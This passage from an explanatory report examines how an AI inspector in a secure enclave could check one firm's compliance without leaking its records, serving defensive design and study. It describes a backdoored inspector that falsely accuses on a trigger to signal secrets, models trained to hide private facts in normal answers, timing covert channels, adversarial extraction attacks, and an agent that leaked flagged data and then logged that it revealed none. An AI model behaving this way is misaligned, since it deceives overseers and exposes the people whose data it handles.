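The full scan gets slower in proportion to the number of records. Duddu and He tested it with up to 80 records and found an overhead of about 2,600% over ordinary search. They call it prohibitive above 100,000 records, and A has 200,000.

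They are surely right about a search service, where someone is waiting for results, but a quarterly inspection can tolerate the delay. At 0.26 seconds per reading, one H100 would complete the eight million readings that B's 40 questions require in about 24 days. Ten H100s would take about two and a half days.

If that still takes too much computation, the inspector could read every record in one category, such as personnel, so that the operator learns only the category. Duddu and He suggest something similar for large databases. Another option is oblivious RAM, a technique that keeps reshuffling the stored records so that an observer cannot tell which one the program is looking up. The computation per lookup grows only with the logarithm of the number of records.

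Duddu and He prefer the scan, partly because scanning beat oblivious RAM in an earlier experiment. That experiment involved looking up entries in a dictionary, where reading an entry takes almost no time. A language model takes a noticeable fraction of a second per record, so hiding 600 lookups would probably take far less time than reading 200,000 records. The inspector would have to make the same number of lookups every time, because the number could reveal something.

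### Breaking into the hardware

An enclave replaces trust in the machine's operator with trust in the company that made the chip and wrote its firmware, and in anyone with physical access to the machine. Biderman and colleagues say they trust NVIDIA and AMD.

In 2025, researchers disclosed two physical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. Both require installing a device inside the machine, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026). TEE.fail works against two of the main enclave products for servers, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. On TDX, the researchers extracted a key used to certify the chip's attestations.

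*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that AMD has mitigated some of these weaknesses. Removing the root cause requires changing the hardware. The paper also describes a software attack on AMD's older EPYC Milan processors that needs no physical access. The attack extracts one of the root secrets on which the chip's attestations rely.

Someone with a stolen attestation key could read A's records without touching the machine that A agreed to use. They could set up an unprotected computer that passes for a genuine enclave, and A might send its records there. So A needs to know which machine it is dealing with and where that machine is, as well as that the chip appears genuine.

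Machines in guarded data centres are harder to attack physically, because outsiders can't easily open them. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) builds on this with a way to show that a protected machine is running in a data centre. Stephenson and colleagues recommend combining enclaves with this kind of proof.

Designs for running AI in enclaves mostly don't address these attacks. *PAL*M* (2026), a design for attesting facts about AI models, excludes physical attacks. Duddu and He exclude side channels, which are indirect leaks through signals such as timing and power use, and so does *OpenPcc*. These exclusions are reasonable for a customer renting a computer from a cloud company that has a reputation to protect, but much less so for A and B, since one of them may have physical access to the machine.

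### Whose building, and whose chip

If the machine is in A's building, A's privacy is well protected. A could open the case and extract everything, but the only records it would find are its own. The risk shifts to B, because A might read B's confidential questions and is well placed to forge the attestations that B relies on to trust the verdicts. The section on proving which program ran covers how far B can rely on those attestations.

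If the machine is in B's building, B has the motive and opportunity to attack it, so A should refuse. A neutral data centre spreads the risk more evenly, but either side could still bribe its staff, so a smaller version of the problem of watching the auditor remains.

Since each firm inspects the other, each could host the machine that reads its own records. That protects input privacy about as well as current hardware can, but each firm then depends on attestations from a machine the other hosts.

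The chip's origin matters when the parties are in different countries. Suppose A is Chinese and B is American. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, so A has to consider that the US government might obtain their signing keys or know of a hidden weakness. A's best protection is again to host the machine and cut it off from every network, so that only the permitted verdicts can leave. A back door is of little use if it can't send anything out. If the chip came from A's own country, B would have reason to doubt it.

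*OpenPcc* applies a related rule to cloud services, under which the company that runs the service should not also vouch for the hardware. It faults Apple's private cloud because Apple does both. For A and B, the rule would also exclude any chip maker that one side's government can pressure.

Stephenson and colleagues propose using several enclaves from different makers. Each holds a share of the decryption key, and nothing can be decrypted unless a set number of them take part. This protects A's records in storage, but the model has to read them as plain text, and the enclave where it does so has access to everything. Splitting that step across enclaves as well would mean running the model under multi-party computation, at the speeds in the table. Today's leading makers are also mostly in one country, so their shares may be less independent than they look.

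### Why a firm might accept the remaining risk

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Richard Nelson described a similar dilemma around 1960. An inventor has to reveal an idea to get paid for it, but a buyer who has seen the idea no longer needs to pay.

Stephenson and colleagues model this as a game. An invention is worth ω if the buyer invests in it, and the inventor can get only a fraction α₀ of that on their own. Without protection, the inventor reveals nothing and earns α₀ω, and the buyer gets nothing. With an enclave, each side sends in an AI agent. The inventor's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent, and they bargain over a price. If they agree, the enclave releases the invention and the payment together; otherwise it deletes everything.

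When the two agents split the gain from the deal evenly, the inventor receives (1 + α₀)/2 of the invention's value. If the invention is worth $10 million and α₀ = 0.4, the inventor makes $4 million alone and $7 million inside the enclave. The buyer keeps the other $3 million, so both prefer the enclave.

The result holds only for secrets up to a certain value, because the companies that supply the enclaves could collude to steal a secret if the gain exceeded the expected penalty. This safe value rises with the size of the penalty, the chance of catching a breach, and the number of suppliers who would have to collude. The inventor reveals everything if the secret is worth less than the safe value, and otherwise reveals only as much as the enclaves can safely protect, which still leaves both sides better off than with no deal. Mistakes by the agents reduce the gains but don't eliminate them,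 provided that the errors are moderate and the buyer's agent has a spending limit.

The same reasoning applies to A and B, although neither is selling anything. Neither would open its files without getting something in return, and each benefits from seeing that the other keeps the agreement. An enclave lets A open its records to an inspector without giving them to B, so A may find it worthwhile to accept an inspection it would otherwise refuse.

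The comparison fails when the secret is too valuable to protect fully. An inventor can then hold back the most sensitive part and still make a sale. But if A holds back its most sensitive records, the hidden delegation may be in those records, so the inspection is much less useful.

The penalty also works less well on a firm that hosts the machine itself. Stephenson and colleagues count on a break-in leaving traces that somebody may notice, but the host may be the only one who ever looks inside the case.

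A could instead delay the inspector's access until the records are less sensitive. Pricing plans, for example, lose most of their value to a rival once the prices are public. If the inspector read each quarter's records six months later, a leak would harm A much less, but B would also learn about any cheating six months later.

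## How much can the inspector's answers give away?

Even a perfectly sealed enclave has to release its verdicts to B. Output privacy depends on what B can work out from those 40 one-word answers, such as who A's customers are or what A plans to launch.

### Counting the possible answers

Each question has four possible verdicts, so 40 questions have 4^40 possible sequences of verdicts, or about 1.2 × 10^24. B cannot tell apart two sets of records that would produce the same 40 verdicts, so this number limits how much B can learn.

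Engineers measure information in bits, where one bit settles one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Rowstron puts the limit for one session at

leak ≤ K × log₂|A|

where K is the number of questions and |A| is the number of permitted answers (this A has nothing to do with firm A). With four verdicts, log₂ 4 = 2, so 40 questions release at most 80 bits. B gains nothing extra by choosing each question after seeing the previous verdict, because there are still only 4^40 ways the session can go.

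An honest inspector would usually release much less. If it answered only true or false, its 40 answers could release at most 40 bits. If B could also predict each answer with 95% confidence, the answers would release about 0.29 bits each on average, or about 11 bits in total.

A language model with 8 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, takes up 128 billion bits, so copying it at 80 bits a quarter would take 400 million years.

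A 256-bit encryption key is also safe for one session. B could ask for the key one bit at a time, an attack Rowstron describes, but at least 176 bits would still be unknown at the end, too many to guess. However, the 80-bit allowance renews every quarter, so B could have the whole key during the fourth inspection if A never changed it. With a 128-bit key, as few as 48 bits could remain unknown after one session. That leaves about 280 trillion possibilities, and a computer could try them all if B had an encrypted file to test them on. So A and B need a limit for the year as well as one for each session.

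### Small secrets fit through easily

Most business secrets contain much less information than a key. Suppose B wants to know in which month A will launch a new mortgage. Two four-way answers can distinguish 16 possibilities, enough to cover the 12 months. B could ask the inspector to answer "true" if the launch falls between January and March, "false" for April to June, "unsure" for July to September and "error" for October to December. A second question in the same style would identify the month within the quarter. If the inspector refused to use its answers as a code, B would need four ordinary yes-or-no questions.

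| What B wants to know | Possibilities | Yes-or-no questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether A is in talks to sell its mortgage business | 2 | 1 |
| The month of a launch | 12 | 4 |
| Next quarter's interest rate, between 2.00% and 11.99% | 1,000 | 10 |
| Which of 8,000 employees reported a manager | 8,000 | 13 |

B could learn all four with 28 of its 40 questions. A would then have lost secrets worth millions, even though the answers stayed within the 80-bit limit.

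B should not be able to ask these questions, since none of them is about who makes decisions. But answers to questions about the agreement can also reveal confidential information. Suppose B asks whether a person approved A's loan to a particular airline. If the verdict is "true" or "false", B learns that the airline is A's customer, and if it is "error", B can probably infer that the airline isn't. B could ask this about 40 companies it wants as clients and learn which of them borrow from A, and every question would look like a proper check on human approval.

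B could instead ask whether any large loan in the quarter lacked a person's approval. That question covers all of A's large borrowers without naming any. So restricting the questions matters at least as much as restricting the number of bits in the answers. Someone has to review the wording of each question before the inspector answers it (see the section on who controls the inspection).

Limiting the number of questions can end an audit before it is finished. In Rowstron's tests on published code, the 21 audits took between 23 and 54 small questions each, and a strict cap of 40 would have cut seven of them short.

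A and B could reduce the leak without asking fewer questions by moving B's question-writing agent into the enclave. The agent could ask any number of small questions, and B would see only the verdicts on its broad questions. Five broad questions would release at most 10 bits. But B would no longer see the answers to the small questions, so it would have to trust the agent's summary of them.

### Why differential privacy fits poorly

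Trask and colleagues name differential privacy as the main technical tool for output privacy. It hides the effect of any one record, which suits a survey, but an inspector looking for hidden delegation has to react to a single record. If A let an AI agent dismiss one employee, the evidence may be a single email, and the verdict has to depend on it.

Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, explain what differential privacy is meant to hide. Their example is a large American study, begun in the 1950s, that established the link between smoking and lung cancer. Because of the study, an insurer can infer that a young chain smoker today has a high risk of cancer. The study did not breach the smoker's privacy, because their data was never in it. An inference breaches a person's privacy only when it depends on that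 person's own record.

Differential privacy therefore hides individual records and leaves general patterns visible, which is nearly the opposite of what A and B need. B is entitled to hear about a violation that may be in a single record, while A's launch date may appear in hundreds of emails, so altering any one of them would not hide it.

The conflict over single violations has a simple formula. Under pure differential privacy, the original and strictest version, replacing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, where e is about 2.718 and ε (epsilon) is the privacy setting. A smaller ε means more privacy. Compare a set of records that contains one violation with an otherwise identical set that contains none:

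chance of an alarm with one violation ≤ e^ε × chance of a false alarm

*Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data* (2025) derives the same inequality to work out how much noise to add to US employment statistics. Suppose the inspector raises a false alarm 1% of the time and ε = 1. Its chance of flagging a real violation is then at most 2.718 × 1%, or about 2.7%, however good the model is.

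Catching a single violation 90% of the time with a 1% false alarm rate requires an ε of at least ln(0.90/0.01), or about 4.5. At that setting, one record can make a result up to 90 times more likely, so the guarantee does little to hide the record.

Under differential privacy, any test for a single record must have many false positives or many misses, according to *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025). *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026) derives a similar limit for pure differential privacy and three looser variants.

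Widespread cheating is easier to detect. Suppose the inspector counts the violations, adds random noise from a Laplace distribution (the standard choice) for ε = 1, and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold set to give false alarms 1% of the time. If each violation appears in one record, the inspector catches a firm with three violations about 20% of the time, one with five about 83% of the time, and one with ten almost always. This might be good enough if A and B wanted to tolerate a few slips and punish only a pattern.

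This doesn't work for forty questions, though, because the privacy losses add up. To keep the total at ε = 1, each question can use only ε = 0.025. The noise then has to be 40 times larger, so A could commit about 156 violations before the inspector had a 50% chance of noticing.

Aid agencies face a similar problem when they use private data to choose who should receive help. *Enabling Humanitarian Applications with Targeted Differential Privacy* (2024) proves that a stronger privacy guarantee makes it harder to pick out the right people. Some other common privacy methods fail because deleting a random part of the data would exclude the deleted people from aid, and adding fake people would divert money to them.

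A more promising idea is to guarantee privacy only to people the search isn't looking for. *Privacy for the Protected (Only)* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2015) divides a population into a protected group and a targeted one, such as terrorists or carriers of an infectious disease. Its algorithms search a social network for targets and add noise to the order in which they investigate people, so that the search reveals little about the protected group.

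For A, the protected records would be those of decisions that people really made. The verdict could depend heavily on the record of a violation but hardly at all on any other record. A perfectly accurate inspector would meet this standard without added noise, because swapping one properly approved dismissal for another would never change its answer. Real inspectors make mistakes, and a false alarm does depend on a protected record. This is still a more sensible aim for A and B than ordinary differential privacy, though neither protects secrets that appear across hundreds of records.

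Ordinary differential privacy is useful when someone wants a total across many firms. Suppose a regulator inspects 500 lenders and publishes how many broke the rules. With ε = 1, the added noise would typically shift the count by about one, so a true figure of 60 might be published as 59 or 62. The public would learn how common cheating is, but the figure would reveal little about whether any particular lender was among the 60. With only two firms, the same noise would make the count nearly useless.

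### Letting the model write freely

If the inspector weren't limited to a fixed list of verdicts, it could explain its answers in sentences, which B would find far more useful. Duddu and He measured how much these explanations might leak.

The experiments used Ministral-8B, Gemma-2-9B and OLMo-2-7B, the same three open models as the timing tests. In one task, each model answered questions about private documents taken from SQuAD, a standard reading test made from Wikipedia passages. A Microsoft program marked the names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers in each document, and the model had to answer without revealing them.

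Duddu and He tried three kinds of question:

- Ordinary questions, with no attempt to extract anything.
- Adversarial questions, which they produced with two known attacks. One searches automatically for wording that breaks the model's restrictions. The other puts a couple of dozen invented examples in front of the question, in which an assistant gives away secrets.
- Indirect questions, which ask the model to describe a secret, spell it out or put it in code.

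They then added two defences. In adversarial training, an attacker alters the model's internal signals to force a leak while the model learns to resist. The other defence is an output filter, a second model that reads each answer before release. If it finds a secret, another step rewrites the answer without it. The table gives the share of answers that revealed a secret, including in paraphrase, across the three models.

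| Type of question | No defence | After adversarial training | After training, with the output filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0–2% | 6–12% | 0–2% |
| Adversarial | 59–100% | 12–21% | 1–3% |
| Indirect | 49–66% | 19–34% | 2–5% |

If only word-for-word copies count, adversarial leakage fell from 57–100% to about 1%. Training alone made the models slightly leakier on ordinary questions, and in a separate database task it raised Gemma's word-for-word leakage on indirect questions from 61% to 89%. The filter cut that to 5%, so much of the protection came from it. In the document task, the defences also lowered the models' scores on general knowledge tests by 0.6 to 5.3 percentage points.

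Duddu and He acknowledge that the true leakage may be higher, because they counted only the secrets that the Microsoft program had marked. They may also have undercounted because they used the same model, Qwen3-8B, both as the filter and as the judge of whether an answer had leaked in paraphrase. The judge may well have missed hints that were too subtle for the filter.

Even a 1–3% success rate is high when B has 40 attempts in a quarter. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one leak would be about 33% at a 1% success rate and about 70% at 3%. A leaked sentence could contain anything, whereas a verdict can leak at most two bits. Ordinary code restricts the output to the four verdicts, so B cannot get an exception through persuasion.

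Models can also leak information when nobody attacks them. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) reports a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. The institutes gave AI agents 12 ordinary office tasks, such as welcoming a new employee, handling a refund or writing public help pages from internal support records. The folders and databases for these tasks also contained information the agents should not pass on, such as passwords, health details and notes about suing a business partner.

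The institutes tested three models, which they did not name, and each institute built its own version of the test. Each model tried each task ten times in each version. The agents completed 15% to 58% of runs correctly and without any data-handling mistake, depending on the model, task set and version. Most failures were small, since the agents met at least 80% of the individual safety criteria in every setting. One model handled data safely in all 60 of its runs on the Singapore tasks in Singapore's version, but in only 60% of its completed runs on the Korean tasks.

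Agents that completed a task correctly did not always protect the data. In the Korean version of the help-page task, one agent met all the correctness criteria but only 58% of the safety criteria. That task is quite similar to an inspector writing a report for B, since both turn internal records into text for outsiders.

In another run, a customer asked for a refund, and the customer's file had an internal warning that the agent was not allowed to mention. The agent reminded itself of this rule, but then sent the customer a message listing the risk level as "critical" and the watchlist status as "flagged". Afterwards, it recorded that it had revealed no internal flags. A therefore can't rely on an inspector's own statement that it kept a secret, and needs a check on the text that leaves the enclave.

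### Leaks around the answer

B also sees when each verdict arrives. In Rowstron's tests, the time to answer ranged from 16 seconds for a simple question to more than 18 minutes for a complex one. The inspector may finish quickly if it finds nothing relevant, but spend ten minutes following up a suspicious email thread. B could then learn from a long wait that there was something to look at, even if the final verdict was "false".

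A dishonest inspector could leak much more through the timing of its answers. If it could delay each answer by any whole number of minutes from 1 to 64, each delay would carry 6 bits, and 40 delays would carry 240 bits, three times as much as the verdicts. Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same time, such as 20 minutes, but did not build this. Forty answers would then take a little over 13 hours, which is acceptable for a quarterly inspection. The inspector would have to return "error" if it ran out of time. A simpler method is to release all 40 verdicts together at an agreed hour, but B could then no longer choose a question based on the previous answer.

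The appeals process described earlier can also leak information, because a model writes the short descriptions of corrections in the public log. Five words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can carry about 66 bits, nearly as much as the whole session. Using a fixed list of reasons, such as "spelling corrected" or "date corrected", would prevent most of this leakage.

Rowstron's protocol also sends B a copy of A's private report, encrypted so that only A can read it. The report includes the full exchange between the inspector and A's systems, and therefore text from the files the inspector opened. B may be able to tell roughly how much the inspector read from the length of the encrypted file. More seriously, if A's key leaks, B could use it to read the report. Giving B only a cryptographic fingerprint of the report would be safer. If A later produced the report in a dispute, B could still check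 that A had not changed it.

### An inspector that uses its verdicts as signals

All of this assumes that the model is trying to answer the question. Suppose B's government secretly influenced the company that trained the model. The model could behave normally in every test, and falsely accuse A on question 17 only if A's records showed that A was about to buy a competitor. A would clear its name on appeal, but B would already know about the planned purchase.

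The limit of two bits per answer still applies, so the signal would be short. But one bit about an acquisition could be very valuable, and the inspector would choose which bit to send. Reviewing B's questions would not help, because the question itself could be proper.

"Unsure" and "error" are especially good for signalling because A can often show that an accusation is false but can't easily show that an inspector should have felt certain. Merging "unsure" and "error" into one answer would leave three verdicts and lower the limit from 80 bits to about 63.

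Using an open model helps because A can examine the same weights and test the model on invented records before the inspection. But A can't test every possible trigger. One proposed safeguard is to run five models from five companies in different countries, with a gate that releases only the majority verdict. At least three of the five would then have to cooperate to send a signal.

That holds when the honest models agree. Suppose four honest models split evenly over whether a manager who skimmed a file for ten seconds really made the decision. A dishonest fifth model can then tip the result either way. B could encourage such splits by asking vague questions, so clear wording protects A's secrets as well as making the verdicts more reliable. Requiring all five to agree would be worse, since any single model could send a signal by turning a clear answer into "unsure".

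The gate should also keep the individual votes inside the enclave. If B learned that the models had split three to two, and which ones had dissented, each dissent would be another signal.

### What a one-word answer costs

Suppose B asks whether any reserved decision lacked a person's approval, and the inspector answers "true". B can't tell whether A dismissed one employee improperly, A let an AI agent approve 300 loans, or the inspector misread a ticket. If the answer is "unsure", B can't tell whether the records were contradictory or missing.

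Rowstron warns against relying on the final one-word summary and recommends reading the full explanation. In the prototype, the requesting party's own agent writes that explanation from the pattern of small answers. When Rowstron had it compare an early draft of the paper with the code, it gave a far more useful answer than "no" by correctly reporting that the code lacked two safeguards in the draft, a minimum number of steps and a limit on questions.

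B could do the same, but it would use up questions. Finding the number of violations, between 1 and 1,000, takes up to ten yes-or-no questions, and finding which of 12 departments was responsible takes up to four more.

A short form would reveal less. After a "true" verdict, the enclave could release three further facts from fixed lists: whether the violation concerned loans or dismissals, which of three months it happened in, and whether there were 1, 2 to 10, 11 to 100 or more than 100 cases. That makes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 combinations, or fewer than 5 bits. B would know how serious the problem was, and A would not have to reveal a customer's name.

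The form still wouldn't let B check the verdict, because B would need to see the evidence. A has that evidence in its private report and could show B the relevant part, but it has little reason to when the verdict is right. After any "true" verdict that A does not successfully appeal, the agreement could instead require A to show the disputed records to a person both firms accept. That person would see a handful of records instead of 200,000.

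## Can the inspector tell whether the records are genuine and complete?

Even an inspector with perfect judgement would clear A if A gave it the wrong records. So B needs to know whether each record came from the source A claims, whether anyone has changed it since, and whether any records are missing. Cryptography is good at verifying where a record came from and whether it has been changed, but it does much less to show that no records are missing. This matters because a firm that wanted to hide AI-made decisions would probably leave out the records of them.

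Two records from the dismissal described earlier serve as examples. One is an email in which the manager approves the dismissal, time-stamped 8:40, twenty minutes before the employee received the letter. The other is the log of the AI agent that drafted and sent the letter. If the email is genuine, the manager's click at eleven only recorded an approval already given.

### The approval email

A's mail server can sign every message it sends, which shows the inspector that the message went through A's server and that nobody has altered it since. But A runs the server and holds the key, so A could write the email in June, backdate it to March and sign it. A signature made with a key on the manager's smart card is stronger evidence, because A's IT staff couldn't produce one without the card.

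Even the manager's own signature shows only that somebody used the manager's key to sign these words, not that the words are true. The manager might sign forty approvals without reading any of the text, which an AI agent prepared, or an agent working on the manager's computer might sign them while the card is in the reader. This is a serious limit here because the agreement is about who made the decision.

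A timestamp shows that an email existed by a certain time. A's server sends the email's fingerprint to an outside timestamping service, which adds the current time and signs the two together. If somebody at A wrote the 8:40 email after lunch to cover for the agent's letter, its earliest possible stamp would also be from after lunch. Linking such stamps in a hash chain stops even the service from slipping in a backdated one unnoticed. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for keeping evidence of what AI agents do, traces this idea to Haber and Stornetta.

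A creates roughly 2,200 records a day and doesn't need a separate stamp for each. It can pair up their fingerprints, take a fingerprint of each pair, and repeat until only one is left. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last fingerprint, the root, commits A to every record below it. To show later that the email was one of 200,000 records in a tree, A supplies the 18 neighbouring fingerprints along the path up to the root, which total about 600 bytes. The method also works for much larger logs. *Right to History* (2026), another design for recording agents' actions, cites a log of 80 million events that needs only a 3-kilobyte proof, and web browsers already rely on similar logs for billions of website certificates.

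The operator of a shared log could show one version to A and another to B. *NovaFabric* guards against this by requiring independent witnesses to sign each new root. A simpler option is for A to sign each root and send it directly to B.

B doesn't have to see the email for any of this. Trask and colleagues point out that newer tools can confirm a single attribute of a record, such as its source or whether its date falls within a given range. The enclave could therefore report only that every approval email has a valid stamp from the right quarter.

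In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet, though not in the newer US post-quantum standards. They didn't name the algorithms. If a common signature method is among them, forgers could create signed records that look old, so A and B should timestamp their existing records again with a post-quantum method while the old signatures are still reliable.

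### The agent's log

Linking log entries in a hash chain reveals any later change to the agent's log, but not a log that was false from the start. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, argues that most current tools for monitoring agents have this flaw, because the software that misbehaves also writes the record of its behaviour, and whoever runs the software can rewrite that record before anyone else sees it. Older methods protect the entries made before an attacker takes over a machine, which doesn't help B because A controlled the machine all along.

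In Figuera's solution, the service on the other end writes the record. When A's agent asks an outside email service to send the dismissal letter, the service signs a receipt with its own key. The receipt gives the type of action, the result, the time, and fingerprints of the input and output. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then posts it to a public log. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop. Here, the receipt would show that the agent sent a letter at nine, whatever A's own log contained.

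The public log also helps if someone steals the service's key. A thief could sign false receipts and put any date on them, so Figuera's protocol relies on the time the log recorded each receipt and rejects any recorded after the service cancelled the key.

Figuera designed this for an owner who doesn't trust the company running the agent. A is both owner and operator, so it could choose not to decrypt an awkward receipt. The log shows an identifier for each agent's access token (its login credential), so the agreement could require A to declare every token and hand over every matching receipt. The inspector still wouldn't see receipts for a token that A never declared.

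Figuera also concedes that an agent that calls no outside service leaves no receipts, so an empty log could mean that the agent was idle or that it was working unobserved. Regular "heartbeat" receipts from a fixed set of services might help, but the protocol doesn't include them yet. No services had adopted the protocol as of May 2026.

### Fetching records without going through A

The enclave could also collect some records itself. In *πCreds*, Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a program in an enclave logs in to a person's accounts, downloads the relevant data and gives it to a language model running there. The model makes a claim about the data, and the enclave signs the claim together with the instructions and the sources. In one example, the model reads someone's bank transactions and the emails that mention "payroll", and concludes that the person has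 had a stable job for over a year. An employer or landlord can check the signature without seeing the transactions.

The download uses TLS, the protocol that encrypts browser connections to online banking, so the enclave can verify that it is connected to the real bank. The bank doesn't have to change anything or even know about the system. The prototype works with financial, health, email and code data.

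For A and B, the enclave could log in to A's payroll provider, its bank and its business email account. This works only if the source is independent, and Breckenridge and colleagues assume that sources don't help the account holder cheat. That is reasonable for a bank, but if A runs its own mail server, even a perfect connection to that server proves only that the emails came from A. An outside email provider is better, but A's administrators may still be able to delete messages before the enclave logs in, unless the agreement requires A to turn on a setting that prevents it.

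Breckenridge and colleagues also define two threats that remain when the enclave and the source both work properly. One is the "source-constrained adversarial example" problem, in which the account holder changes what the source contains by legitimate means in order to mislead the model. They tested this with a model that rated people's knowledge of electronics out of 10 from their Amazon purchases. Without an attack, its scores differed from those of three stronger models by 0.45 points on average. Adding $20 of well-chosen purchases to a history worth about $550 raised the average error to 1.24 points, and adding $100 raised it to 1.75.

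The attacker in that test could add only products that Amazon really sells. When the attacker could write anything into the data, they could move the score as far as they liked, at no cost. A's emails are much closer to this second case, because A's staff can write whatever they want in them. A manager could paste "I have reviewed the file and decided" into a hundred genuine, correctly signed emails in a few minutes. (Hidden instructions to the model are the extreme version, covered in the section on the inspector's judgement.) So for A and B, authentic data from a bank is much stronger evidence than authentic data from A's own staff. It also helps to use only records timestamped before A knew what B would ask.

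In the other threat, "authenticated covert predicate poisoning", the party that chooses the model trains it to hide a private fact in a normal-looking answer, for example by ending a score in 0 for women and 5 for men. When answers were unrestricted, the trained model revealed the person's gender 97–100% of the time. When each score had to stay within 5 points of the honest score on a 100-point scale, this fell to 55–65%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. An answer limited to four verdicts can hide less than a score out of 100, but A should still refuse any model that B has trained privately.

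### What a fingerprint leaves out

An inspection can give B a positive commitment, meaning assurance that the inspector asked the agreed questions about a particular set of records. B also wants a negative commitment, meaning assurance that A isn't making reserved decisions out of the inspector's view, and the positive commitment doesn't provide that.

The file fingerprints in Rowstron's protocol stop A from swapping or editing a file during the inspection. But if A first moves the files on 300 AI-approved loans to another folder, the fingerprint of the remaining files is still valid. It proves which files A showed the inspector, and no mathematics applied to those files can prove that none are missing. A's agent also makes the fingerprints at the start of the session, so A could edit or remove files in the week before.

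A can too easily tamper with data that it submits itself, so it would be better for the inspector to connect to A's live systems and run its own queries. A would then have to falsify the systems its staff use every day, which is harder than preparing a doctored copy once a quarter. However, a direct connection may give the inspector more access than A wants, and it covers only the systems that somebody connected. It would miss an AI agent running on a separate cloud account.

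Fingerprints work better if A sends them to B as it creates the records. Suppose A's systems send B a new root every hour. A would have to decide within the hour which records to hide, long before it knew B's questions. Hourly roots also stop a dishonest firm from writing a missing email thread after the inspector asks for it, because a thread from March counts only if its fingerprint is in a root from March. A should send a root every hour, even when there are no new records, so that B can't learn when A is busy.

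Numbering records makes omissions easier to see. If the mail server numbers each message and A hands over messages 4,017 and 4,019 but not 4,018, a simple program will find the gap. A could still send sensitive messages through a system that doesn't number them.

Proof that a receipt is in a shared log doesn't show that the operator returned every receipt that matched a search, as Figuera explains. To address this, the operator could sign a statement that the results are complete, the reader could download the whole log and search it directly, or services could post every receipt to several independent logs.

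Someone also has to look for systems that nobody mentioned. A person with wide access could visit A every few months, check that the live connections still reach the systems A really uses, and ask staff how dismissals and loans get decided in practice. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, set a precedent by placing a tester inside Anthropic. The visitor would remember what they saw, so this brings back some of the problem of watching the auditor. But the visitor mostly needs to learn which systems exist and can leave reading the emails to the inspector.

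### Checking against what outsiders know

Many of A's decisions leave traces that A doesn't control. A's bank has a record of every loan it pays out, its payroll provider knows who has left, and borrowers have their contracts. The employee who got the letter at nine has a copy that shows when their own email provider received it.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on lessons from arms control for AI agreements, describes a similar arrangement for the United States and China. Companies would have to keep tamper-evident records of their use of AI chips. A joint body would compare these records with chip inventories and other monitoring data, and could ask for closer access if something didn't match.

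For A and B, the enclave could take a list of loans and dismissals from the outside sources, pick some at random and look for each one in A's records. If a fraction f of the outside matters is missing from the records, the chance of finding at least one gap in n random checks is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 2% of matters are missing, an inspector who makes 150 checks has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, because the chance of finding none is 0.98^150, or about 5%.

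| Share of outside matters missing | Chance that 150 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 100% | 29 |
| 2% | 95% | 149 |
| 1% | 78% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 14% | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed is about 3 divided by the missing share. It hardly depends on the total number of matters, so a large lender needs about as many checks as a small one. The enclave can check the whole list if it is available in digital form. Sampling matters when a bank or a customer has to look things up by hand.

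The matters to be checked must be chosen at random, and A must not know which ones until it has submitted its fingerprints. Otherwise, it could fill in those 150 files and leave the rest out. Each firm could contribute a secret random number, and the enclave could combine them to make the selection, so that neither firm controls it.

Records also go missing for innocent reasons. If 1% of outside matters have no record because of filing mistakes, 150 checks would have a 78% chance of finding at least one such gap. One missing file therefore isn't proof of cheating, and the agreement has to set in advance how many gaps lead to a closer look.

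How much missing data is acceptable is partly a political question, as Daley shows with the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. These numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept rather than a seismologist's estimate. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Daley also warns that every extra source of evidence can reveal more than the answer to the question. An inspector could learn a lot about A's business from a bank's list of payments, so the matching has to stay inside the enclave.

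Another, more basic limit is that outside evidence shows that A dismissed somebody, but rarely who at A made the decision. A could keep a complete file on every loan and dismissal and leave out only the messages in which an AI agent made the choice.

### What the AI can notice

To find those omissions, the inspector has to look for signs of missing records in the ones it has. Emails refer to other emails, tickets mention meetings, and letters have drafts. If each of A's 200,000 records contained two such references, checking all 400,000 at half a minute each would take people as long as reading the records. Ordinary code can match replies to the messages they answer, and a model can interpret references such as "see the memo I sent on Tuesday". The model can also detect that a file's approval is dated before its creation, or that a reply answers a question that doesn't appear in the records.

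The inspector may learn more from the pattern of gaps than from any one gap. People delete emails and settle things by phone, so a few references will always point to something that isn't in the records. But if this is true of 1% of references in most of A's records and 8% in threads about dismissals, B has good reason to be suspicious. B would not have proof, since A's personnel department may just prefer the phone.

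Models are much worse at noticing what is absent than at judging what is present. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested this on notes of medical consultations. A model read the transcript of a consultation and checked a note about it for errors. It rated a flawed note lower than a clean version of the same note 79–94% of the time when the error was an addition or a change, but only 50–63% of the time when the error was an omission (chance is 50%).

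Rewording the instructions barely helped, but changing the task did. The best method told the model to list the facts in the transcript first and then check the note for each one. It flagged 37% of notes with omissions, compared with 8% for the best ordinary method, and both wrongly flagged about 6% of clean notes. This is a big improvement, but the method still missed nearly two thirds of the notes with omissions. A and B could do something similar by having the inspector list the records a dismissal should produce, such as a draft, a discussion, an approval and a letter, and then look for each.

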